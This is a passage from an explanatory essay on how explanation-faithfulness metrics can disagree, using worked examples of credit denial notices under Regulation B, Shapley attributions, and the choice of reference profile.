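Each notice is best on at least one measure. (Replacing utilization with history in the second row gives the same scores.) If the applicant had to lower the log-odds by 3.5 to qualify, correcting utilization would be enough, but correcting delinquency alone or inquiries alone would not. If the lender's record of utilization is wrong, a notice that names only delinquency and inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check that record.

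Single corrections aren't always the right measure, though. Suppose instead that a penalty of 4 applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a measure based on single corrections gives each factor 0, and the notice might omit the largest penalty. The Shapley value gives each factor 2.

US rules settle some of these choices. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. A lender can't list a plausible reason that its model ignored. In 2025 regulators withdrew their guidance on notices involving complex algorithms, and a 2026 rule narrowed another part of Regulation B, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

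There is less agreement about which reference profile to use, and the choice matters even in a model without interactions. Suppose a score adds 0.05 for each percentage point of utilization and 0.5 for each inquiry, and the applicant has 80% utilization and six inquiries.

| Compared with | Effect of utilization | Effect of inquiries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A borderline approved applicant (70%, two inquiries) | 0.5 | 2.0 | Inquiries |
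| An excellent applicant (10%, one inquiry) | 3.5 | 2.5 | Utilization |

Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, though its published illustration uses a much stronger profile. The rules partly support a reference near the threshold. They offer two example methods, one comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and the other with all applicants, but require neither.

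No rule specifies how to divide an effect that two factors produce together, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Splitting the effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but naming the factors whose correction would matter most would better help the applicant improve or correct an error. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between these aims, and they leave the rating rule and the method of combining results for later work.

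### How much a choice of question can excuse

The view that metrics address different questions accounts for only part of their disagreement. It applies to attributions and rationales, and to metrics that change the model's input while leaving the model fixed. It does not cover metrics that retrain the model after removing features, or the metrics for written explanations that Zaman and Srivastava tested. Researchers who study circuits may also disagree about what faithfulness is, since some want an account of the model's internal computation as well as its output.

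A difference in replacement values can be a source of error or a choice about what to measure. For the loan applicant, the reference profile is part of the question, because "worse than a borderline applicant" and "worse than an excellent one" are different claims, and a lender could mean either. For a photograph, a user who asks whether the classifier relied on a dog's ears probably doesn't care whether the ears are covered with a black patch or a blurred one. The patch is only a way to remove the ears, so if the two patches lead to different answers, at least one of them removes the ears poorly. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that replacement values can fall into either category, depending on the setting.

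A metric is unreliable, whatever question it is meant to answer, if noise too faint to change a prediction changes its ranking of explanation methods, as happened with faithfulness correlation. A metric therefore still needs testing after someone has specified the claim it should test. Shanklin and colleagues accept that disagreement can have more than one source at once.

A greater danger is that a freely chosen specification could justify almost any explanation. Hsia and colleagues' wrapped classifier lost confidence when they removed randomly chosen words, so judged by comprehensiveness, those words were a fairly good explanation. To reject them, a critic has to argue that the comparison inputs were inappropriate, perhaps because nobody would send the classifier such texts. That argument is about the explanation's purpose, and it can't be derived from the score.

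Shanklin and colleagues guard against this by asking for reasons from outside the metric, namely what form the explanation takes, which rules govern it and what purpose it serves. This works best when someone gives those reasons before seeing the scores. Even then, it leaves room for choice, because two lenders with identical models and good arguments could send the same applicant different explanations. A lender that compared both notices first could send whichever was harder to contest.
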